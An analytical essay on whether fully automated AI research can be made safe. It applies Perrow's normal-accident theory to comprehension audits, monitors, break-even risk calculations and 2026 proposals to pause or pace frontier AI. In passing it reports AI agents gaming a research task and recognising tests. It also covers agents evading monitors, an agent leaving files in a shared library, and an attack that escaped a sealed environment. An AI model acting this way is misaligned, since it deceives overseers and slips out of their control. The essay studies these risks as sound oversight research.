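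Nuclear power was harder to make safe. Regulators at first relied on a containment building strong enough to hold the worst credible accident. From the mid-1960s, reactors were so large that nobody could guarantee the building would hold, and regulators had to prevent every possible cause of a meltdown. They could never be sure that their list of causes was complete. The accident at Three Mile Island followed a sequence that was not on the list, although the containment building still trapped most of the radioactive material.

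AI research may be going through the same change. Developers can let a model misbehave and learn from the result as long as the test environment contains it. Once the environment might leak, they have to anticipate everything the model might do. The attack on Hugging Face began in an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

AI developers also get less clear feedback than biologists did. Unlike a bacterium, an AI model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence that advanced models can often tell a test from real use.

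Even the American record is only partly reassuring, since the book covers one country and leaves out military technology. Morone and Woodhouse also thought the government was probably not cautious enough about the greenhouse effect, where mistakes take decades to show and are hard to reverse. Their strategies seem most useful for AI's smaller and more visible failures. A flaw that stays hidden for several generations of models is more like the greenhouse effect.

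### Slack and human approval

The simplest way to make an AI pipeline less tightly coupled is to add pauses. A company could require a person to approve each large training run, each new model added to the research and each change to the monitoring system. In 2024 a group of scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

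Approval is worth little if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models.

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review code in about 2,100 public AI projects. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes that showed signs of AI use and to 46 percent for the others. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This is what one would expect if reviewers were working as hard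 as before and falling behind, though comments are only a rough measure of attention and public projects may differ from those inside the leading companies.

### Audits of understanding

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a "comprehension audit" to find out whether the people in charge still understand the work. It has six stages and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate.

1. Outside experts join the company for months, as embedded evaluators would, and learn how its systems work.
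2. They follow the research, looking for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They choose a piece of work to audit, such as an experiment or a change to the training method. They pick some at random and others because something looks wrong.
4. They call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. For every important question, at least one of them must know the answer.
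5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company stops developing that piece of work and holds back any release that depends on it, including for internal use, until the staff can show that they understand it. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw earlier releases. Staff can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in place meanwhile.
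6. A review board looks for trends across the company and checks the auditors' own work.

A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1 percent. If only one piece in twenty would fail, a 99 percent chance requires 90 audits.

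Audits are much less likely to catch a single dangerous piece of work. If a company completes 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and audits 17 at random, each has a 1.7 percent chance of being audited. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing work that looks risky, but audits mainly test the organisation.

Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. Staff might cram for the examination, so they get little notice and have to say what they understood when they did the work. They might become scapegoats for a system that nobody could follow, so a failure must not count against them personally. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might be lenient, and the best protection is a law that stops companies from choosing their own auditors. Nobody has piloted the method yet.

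A more serious limitation is that the audit cannot show that a model is safe. Nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do, so the auditors sensibly don't expect staff to explain it. Engineers could therefore pass by explaining exactly how they trained a model, without knowing whether it had acquired aims they didn't intend. The audit can still show that people understand the training process, which would help them notice and correct mistakes.

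### Improvement against a fixed test

Other remedies keep people out of the loop and try to make the loop safer. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI repeatedly improve a model's resistance to harmful requests. In each round, automated attackers try to trick the current model into giving unsafe answers. The system turns the successful attacks into training material, tests several training recipes on a small scale and runs the best ones in full. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. If no version passes, the process stops.

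The model changes from round to round, but the search procedure and the tests stay the same. A system that could rewrite its own tests might appear to improve by making them easier. The limits on lost ability are also set relative to the original model, not the previous version. If each version could be 5 percent worse than the one before, ten rounds could remove 40 percent of the original ability without breaking the rule.

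Zheng and colleagues tried this on four models. They measured the results partly with a multi-turn attack that was not used in training. Its average success rate fell from 86 percent to 31 percent. The attack succeeded 57 percent of the time against the best of the leading commercial models they tested.

This is good evidence that automated research can improve at least one kind of safety, and that the gains can carry over to new attacks. But the tests measure only whether a model resists people who want it to do harm, not whether it would cheat on a research task, break out of a test or pass a flaw on to its successor. Nearly a third of the attacks still worked, which would be a poor result for a safeguard against catastrophe. A fixed test also becomes less informative if models learn to recognise it, so people would have to replace it periodically.

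### Monitors and responsibility

Researchers can also probe a model's internal activity while it works, which can reveal information that its written output does not. Lermen reports that in tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, probes found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29 percent of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1 percent. When researchers suppressed those internal signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

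Most monitoring still relies on what models write and do. Models don't always put their real reasoning into words, and some researchers are developing models that reason without words because this may be more efficient. Lermen points out that an automated researcher told to improve efficiency might adopt such a method on its own initiative, making its successors harder to monitor. Outside testers have also found ways for agents to evade the monitoring companies already use.

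Some organisational remedies take little effort, such as making a particular agent responsible for raising the alarm. Leveson and colleagues note that accidents can happen when two people share control of a process and each thinks the other is dealing with a problem. On an aircraft carrier, every sailor knows that he must act. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no such duty, and none alerted the staff. However, if the agent given this duty is a copy of the others, it may miss the same problems they do.

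### Too much to read

Lermen argues that there will soon be far too much automated research for people to oversee in any meaningful way. He imagines 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, for a total of around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of what the AI researchers would produce.

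People would therefore have to rely on summaries, and each page of summary would have to cover about 10,000 pages of the AI researchers' output. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of AI researchers keeps pace, their output will grow more than a hundredfold in four years, and by 2030 each page of summary will have to cover about a million pages.

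No manager reads everything that a large company's staff write, and much of what AI agents produce is routine. Reviewers can keep up with any volume of work by sampling it, as long as the problem they are looking for is common enough. If one page in a thousand shows signs of cheating, 3,000 pages picked at random have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such page, whether the full record has a million pages or a trillion.

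Random sampling fails when the problem is rare. In Lermen's example, each page has a one-in-10,000 chance of being read by a person. The trouble at OpenAI began with one agent that discovered it could leave files in a shared library, and random sampling would almost certainly have missed that. People would need an automated monitor to pick out the important page, and they would have to trust its judgement. Lermen considers this circular, since a trustworthy AI overseer is among the things alignment research has yet to produce.

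The problem may be less circular than he suggests. An overseer doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to be useful, and companies can measure how often it fails. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to do this by secretly instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments and seeing whether the usual oversight catches it. Such tests only measure how well the overseer catches the kinds of sabotage that the testers think of.

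Drills might also help with Lermen's worry that people stop checking a system that usually works. The Navy avoids this with constant practice and new crew members. An AI company could plant faults for its reviewers to find, so that they don't get used to finding nothing.

### Is a pipeline with human approval still fully automated?

An AI research pipeline that needs human approval to proceed is not fully automated. Adding human approval to make fully automated AI research safe therefore means giving up full automation. This is a restriction in Perrow's sense, since it allows the technology only in a certain form.

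Comprehension audits are a restriction too, because people who have to understand and answer for each piece of work cannot leave all the decisions to AI. Fixed tests, automated monitors, separated systems and compulsory delays are different because people design them in advance, and the pipeline can then run without anyone's approval.

Perrow's third premise can therefore be true of the fully automated pipeline and false of a partly automated one. Nobody has yet shown that automated safeguards alone would prevent a catastrophe. Bodkin and colleagues cite two groups that want to automate AI research completely, and both acknowledge that making it safe is an unsolved problem. But Perrow made a stronger claim about nuclear power, that no human effort could make it safe. There is little basis for saying this about AI research, where the methods are new and most design choices are still open.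 Bodkin and colleagues recommend keeping people in the loop until someone can show that the pipeline is safe without them. The evidence supports that recommendation, but it doesn't support giving up full automation permanently.

The restriction also has to hold in practice. If a manager approves every training run after glancing at a summary, the human decision is only a formality, and the pipeline would behave almost exactly as if it were fully automated.

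Faster research will make careful approval harder to defend. If the automated part of a development cycle takes 60 days and people need two weeks to decide whether to continue, their review makes the cycle about a quarter longer. If the automated part shrinks to two days, the same review makes the cycle eight times as long. The company will have a much stronger reason to skip the review, even though reviewers will have at least as much to understand.

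## What would be lost and what could take its place

Perrow's fourth premise is that society can do without the technology and bear the loss. The obvious alternative to fully automated AI research is AI research that people still direct. Society would therefore lose only the added benefits of full automation, and would keep most of what AI can do.

Suppose a cure for some disease requires an AI model that would take ten years to develop without help from AI. If people directing AI can work four times as fast, the model arrives in two and a half years. If full automation makes research ten times as fast, it arrives in one. If testing and approving the cure then takes six years, patients get it after eight and a half years with people directing AI, or seven with full automation. Compared with full automation, having people direct AI would delay the cure by 18 months, and doing the research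 without any help from AI would delay it by nine years.

These numbers are invented, and the gap would be much larger if full automation led to runaway growth that human-directed research could not match.

### Three substitutes

People could keep directing AI research while AI does most of the work. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. This substitute could bring the same kinds of benefits as full automation, but only as fast as people can make decisions. Many of the dangers would remain, because people would still be building more capable models.

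Another substitute is specialised AI for science and medicine. In *Stop!*, a plea to everyone building frontier AI, Ralston (2026) recommends self-driving cars and systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A specialised system can do one step of a scientific project extremely well, but it can't decide which disease mechanism to investigate or combine evidence from several fields. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that specialised AI could also help more people make biological weapons.

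Society could also make better use of the models it already has. Anthropic would expect major changes even if AI stopped improving today. Its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's effort to find such flaws in important software. People now find flaws faster than they can fix them, so having more people to fix them would help more than a better model. But existing models cannot make discoveries that are beyond their abilities, however widely people use them.

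### How large the loss would be

Delay matters to Amodei because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If full automation brought forward cures that would prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

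Supporters of automation can add that AI might also speed up safety research, and that a country or company that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Economic growth matters too, especially to people who are poor now.

Yet Amodei does not defend full automation. He writes that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and he wants to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. His argument gives a strong reason to keep developing AI, but a much weaker one to remove people from the process.

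Ralston thinks the loss would be bearable. He agrees that advanced AI will probably save lives and that stopping might cause short-term economic pain. But he thinks society has only begun to benefit from today's models, and that the medical gains require neither general superintelligence nor self-improving AI.

Bostrom generally favours moving quickly, but part of his argument supports Ralston. He doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates soon, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. Faster AI research does little to shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years.

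Ralston's argument is strongest where trials and institutions limit the speed of progress. It is weaker for diseases like Alzheimer's, where scientists still don't know what would work and better AI might avoid decades of failed research. He also wants researchers to stop building advanced general AI altogether, not just to end full automation. That would sacrifice the benefits of human-directed research too, and he doesn't estimate how many lives would be lost as a result.

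### Can people direct automated safety research?

If making AI safe requires full automation, giving it up could be self-defeating. The best evidence on this comes from two experiments at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment on weak supervision, in which a stronger model learns from examples labeled by a weak model. This setup imitates the problem of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent.

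The researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods. The nine agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, worked for five days and shared their findings on a forum. Each agent cost about $22 per hour.

The agents had developed their methods on one task, judging which of two chatbot replies was better. Their best method closed 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on code. The second-best method closed 75 percent of the gap on mathematics but made the model worse at code.

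Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's normal training system. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report an improvement of only half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the large model's opinion. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the models and data the agents had worked with.

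Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result.

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents repeatedly devised training methods and tested them on small models. They closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The agents' methods beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents had an advantage, because they could test and revise their ideas more than a hundred times, while the researchers could not revise theirs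 at all.

This time the work carried over better to a large model. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but the tests covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

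In both experiments, people chose the problem, decided how to measure success, and set rules against cheating. The experiments therefore show how much people can gain from automated safety research without giving up control of it.

People may still contribute less than one would hope. In April, giving each agent a vague starting direction raised the agents' score from almost three times the human researchers' score to more than four times. In August, starting the agents from researchers' own ideas made no difference. People may soon be useful mainly for deciding what to measure and checking the results. This smaller job is vital because, as Chen and colleagues warn, automated research is more dangerous when people can't judge its results reliably.

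### A break-even sum

The threshold formula also applies to delayed cures. Giving up full automation saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than the number of deaths the delay would cause divided by the number a catastrophe would cause.

The table assumes that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The table is only an illustration, because nobody knows how long the delay would be or how many people would die because of it.

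| Cost of delay | Lives lost | Break-even fall in risk | The same if 100 billion future people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 million a year for 2 years** | 12 million | 0.15 percentage points | 0.011 points |
| **30 million a year for 10 years** | 300 million | 3.75 percentage points | 0.28 points |

If giving up full automation would lower the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, then doing so is worth the short delay. To justify the long delay, the risk would have to fall by nearly four percentage points, for example from 10 percent to about 6. The long-delay case assumes that full automation would transform medicine, since thirty million lives a year is almost half of all deaths, and that human-directed research would take ten years to catch up.

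Counting future generations lowers the threshold because a catastrophe would prevent them from existing, whereas people born after the delay would get the cures anyway. But if society would never get the cures without full automation, every later generation would go without them, so counting those generations would increase the loss from giving up automation as well as the loss from a catastrophe.

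The case for caution can rest on the interests of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the interests of all future people, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

Perrow would distrust this calculation, as he distrusted risk assessment in general, but it helps show what people disagree about. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 25 only because of the assumptions about delay, so two people with the same fears about AI could reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about medicine.

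The sum also depends on how much giving up automation would lower the risk, which may be very little if a less careful rival automates anyway. And it has to include the harm done by the alternative, which Perrow largely neglected in the case of coal.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. He assumed that AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but might kill everyone at the start. Society should take the gamble if the probability of survival multiplied by welfare with AI is greater than welfare without it. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

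1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

The answer depends on how much people gain from becoming richer and on whether AI also helps them live longer.

| Value of extra income | Largest acceptable risk if lifespans stay the same | If AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Each doubling of income adds about as much as the last** | 35% | 57% |
| **Extra income soon adds little (γ = 2)** | 4.9% | 29% |
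| **Extra income adds even less (γ = 3)** | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The number γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 percent to about 7 percent, because money can improve a life only so much. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, since living longer directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

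These figures overstate the risk worth taking for full automation, because Jones compares AI with no AI at all. Suppose human-directed research would permanently supply half of the extra growth and half of the fall in the death rate. Under Jones's formula with γ at 2, the acceptable extra risk from full automation is then about 15 percent instead of 29. If human-directed research would instead supply all the benefits but two years later, the acceptable extra risk is about 1.3 percent, and with a ten-year delay it is about 6 percent. Both delay figures are higher than the results of the break-even sum but much closer to them than to 29 percent.

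The same distinction explains why giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In a version of Jones's model with infinite wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all future generations live longer. That reasoning works only if people could never get those longer lives another way.

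Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Perrow would strongly disagree, because he gave special weight to the loss of whole communities.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the danger would usually be justified, even without counting future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

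The same reasoning applies to income that society gives up. If abandoning full automation lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would be worth giving up as much as about 6 percent of annual income for 20 years. But the benefit depends on the precaution working. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount to spend averaged just over 8 percent of GDP across Jones's simulations but was zero in about a third of them, where the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it.

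### Bostrom on waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die without a medical breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch that might kill everyone would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk was below

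1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom considers only people already alive, so he leaves out the future generations Perrow most wanted to protect.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never having it. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make it safer. In his model, the average person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during a one-year wait. If the launch risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points. That reduction barely justifies the wait, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years.

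Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its 1-in-40 annual chance of death would mean 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. With the real death rate and his other assumptions, the best delay in the 20 percent example is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

Better medicine would also make it easier to wait for superintelligence, if it came from other sources. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today could still expect to benefit from it. Specialised medical AI could save lives and give safety researchers more time.

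Bostrom advises moving quickly towards human-level AI and then being ready to pause before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from studying the actual system. Full automation might speed up development but make pausing harder. In his model, the best policy is to launch if test results are good and wait if they are bad. He stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them. In a fully automated pipeline, no person would decide between one model and the next whether to go ahead or wait.

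## How abandonment and restriction differ from pauses and slowdowns

Hardly anyone in the AI industry wants to abandon automated research in Perrow's sense. The proposals that attracted support in 2026 were for pauses, slowdowns and bans that might eventually end, and people on every side used these words loosely. Five questions help distinguish the responses: what stops, for how long, what triggers the stop, what ends it, and who has to prove what.

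| | Abandonment | Restriction | Pause | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | The whole technology | Certain forms, places or amounts of it | All work of a stated kind | Nothing, but work goes on at a limited rate |
| **For how long** | For good | As long as the danger lasts | Until a date or a condition | As long as safety work would otherwise fall behind |
| **What triggers it** | A judgement that the danger is permanent and not worth bearing | A danger in one part of the technology | A warning sign or an agreement | Progress that outruns safety work |
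| **What ends it** | Nothing | Evidence that the danger has gone | The date or the condition | Safety work catching up |
| **Who must prove what** | Anyone who wants the technology back must reopen the whole decision | Users must show that they are within the limits | With a date, those who want to extend it; with a condition, those who want to resume | Developers must show that they have made one model safe before building the next |

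The burden of proof depends on how a pause ends. If it ends on a date, work resumes unless someone makes a convincing case for extending it. If it ends on a condition, work stays stopped until someone shows that the condition holds. This difference matters for AI because the evidence is often unclear, and the default then determines whether work resumes. Anthropic makes a similar point in its essay on self-improvement, writing that a credible pause needs a stated trigger, a stated end and someone to adjudicate.

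### Bans that last until someone proves safety

A pause makes sense if people can make the technology safe before the pause ends, and abandonment makes sense if they can't, which is Perrow's third premise. For someone who accepts that premise, the only benefit of a two-year pause is two years without an accident. Someone who rejects it has little reason to give up the technology's benefits permanently. A restriction makes sense if people can separate the dangerous part of the technology from the rest, and a slowdown makes sense if much of the danger comes from speed.

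A ban "until proven safe" is hard to classify when no proof is in sight, because it has a stated end but may never reach it. If the chance of finding the proof is one in ten each year, the ban lasts ten years on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, it lasts a thousand years on average, which amounts to abandonment for everyone now alive.

Calling a ban conditional rather than permanent still matters in one respect, because people might lift a conditional ban by mistake. Without that risk, a conditional ban would seem at least as good as abandonment when nobody knows whether automated research can ever be safe. If it can't, the two have the same effect, and if it can, the conditional ban eventually ends and society gets the benefits. But if a regulator reviews the evidence once a year and has a 5 percent chance each time of wrongly declaring the technology safe, the chance of at least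 one mistake in 20 years is 64 percent. Perrow thought organisations often ignored warnings, so he would probably expect worse odds. Abandonment is harder to reverse, which helps protect against such mistakes but could also keep society from getting the benefits if the technology really becomes safe.

A conditional ban also depends on someone looking for the proof and being able to do so without breaking the ban. This is a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence, because researchers can't test a system that nobody may build. It is less serious for a ban on full automation. Companies can learn a lot from pipelines in which people still approve each step, so they could still gather most of the relevant evidence.

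### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to spend the time agreeing on shared safety rules. No leading developer announced a pause. The proposal is the clearest example of a pause that ends on a date, since it set no condition for resuming training.

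It also had no trigger beyond general alarm. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published later that year by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed one. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, all the developers would pause the relevant work until they had precautions in place. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent thought AI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

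The Future of Life Institute's new statement, issued in October 2025, had a different target and no end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It is also the hard case described above, because nobody has said what evidence would produce such a consensus.

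The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, turned a similar demand into a draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI. The limits would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, and governments would have to prove to one another that they were complying. The treaty would restrict research by people as well as by AI, so it goes much further than a ban on automating AI research.

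### What the industry proposes

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this as asking AI labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic did not promise to pause, and its stated condition depends on what competitors do rather than how dangerous the models are. The offer covers frontier development generally, and Anthropic did not say what would end the pause.

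On July 28, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, did too. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

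They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. In the text Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they explain that society may need "the option to buy time" while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

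A request as modest as pacing could attract people who disagree about much else. Mowshowitz quotes two of them in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Drake Thomas of Anthropic thinks there is something like a 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Dean Ball, a policy writer, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence, and he has in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI progress much faster than it is today. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

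Coordinated pacing soon gained support from outside the industry. In a September letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that such pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

That month Amodei went further than the July letter and wrote that developers must slow down now. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He was not calling for a halt to training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

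1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation such as METR permanent access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess training pipelines as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
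3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the outside evaluators will have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and can publish without its editorial control. The third step would start with deals that benefit every country, such as a ban on using AI to create bioweapons.

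Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken a promise can publish the finding, but can't fine the company or stop a training run. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. He seems right about the evaluators' power, but publication has some value, since METR's findings have already given outsiders evidence they would not otherwise have.

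The second step has a legal problem because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the companies already ahead.

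By early December Amodei had published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "a speed limit to prevent full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The speed limit is the closest any leading AI company has come to proposing a restriction on the fully automated pipeline, rather than a general slowdown.

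### Calls to stop self-improvement, and a lawsuit

Other people want to limit self-improvement immediately. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in September that countries hosting AI should "come together around agreed red lines" (Citizen Digital, *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*). More specifically, he wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have done the work to make it safe, a demand Brakel (2026) endorsed in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, also wanted governments to invest in ways of checking how others use their chips, and not to shield AI companies from liability.

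The Future of Life Institute took a harder position in November. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and support binding laws that make its competitors stop too. The institute pointed out that Anthropic had told prospective investors it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Amodei also has doubts about self-improvement, so he and Aguirre disagree less about the danger than about whether Anthropic may keep pursuing it until a law applies to everyone.

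Two other demands that summer and autumn covered frontier models generally. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to pause AI development as their own safety policies had promised. In November a group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), reported that the nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity. Unlike the other proposals, a lawsuit requires the plaintiffs to prove their case before any development stops.

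| Proposal | Target | What would end it | Closest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open letter, March 2023** | Models above GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months | Pause |
| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Restriction, perhaps permanent |
| **Machine Intelligence Research Institute treaty, 2025** | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Development without catastrophic risk becoming possible | Restriction |
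| **Anthropic's offer, June 2026** | Frontier models generally | Not stated | Pause, if others join |
| **"Pacing the Frontier", July 2026** | Automated research | Nothing to end, since it seeks only the means to slow down | Preparation for a slowdown |
| **Türk and the Future of Life Institute, September 2026** | Automated research | Research that makes it safe | Restriction |
| **Amodei's three steps, September 2026** | Frontier models generally | Not stated | Slowdown |
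| **Lawsuit, November 2026** | Frontier models generally | Whatever the court decided | Halt of unknown length |

None of these is abandonment. Even the strictest leave some way for the work to resume.

### What OpenAI put on hold

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI blocked its frontier models from running in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the other tasks one at a time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, without giving a date, while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

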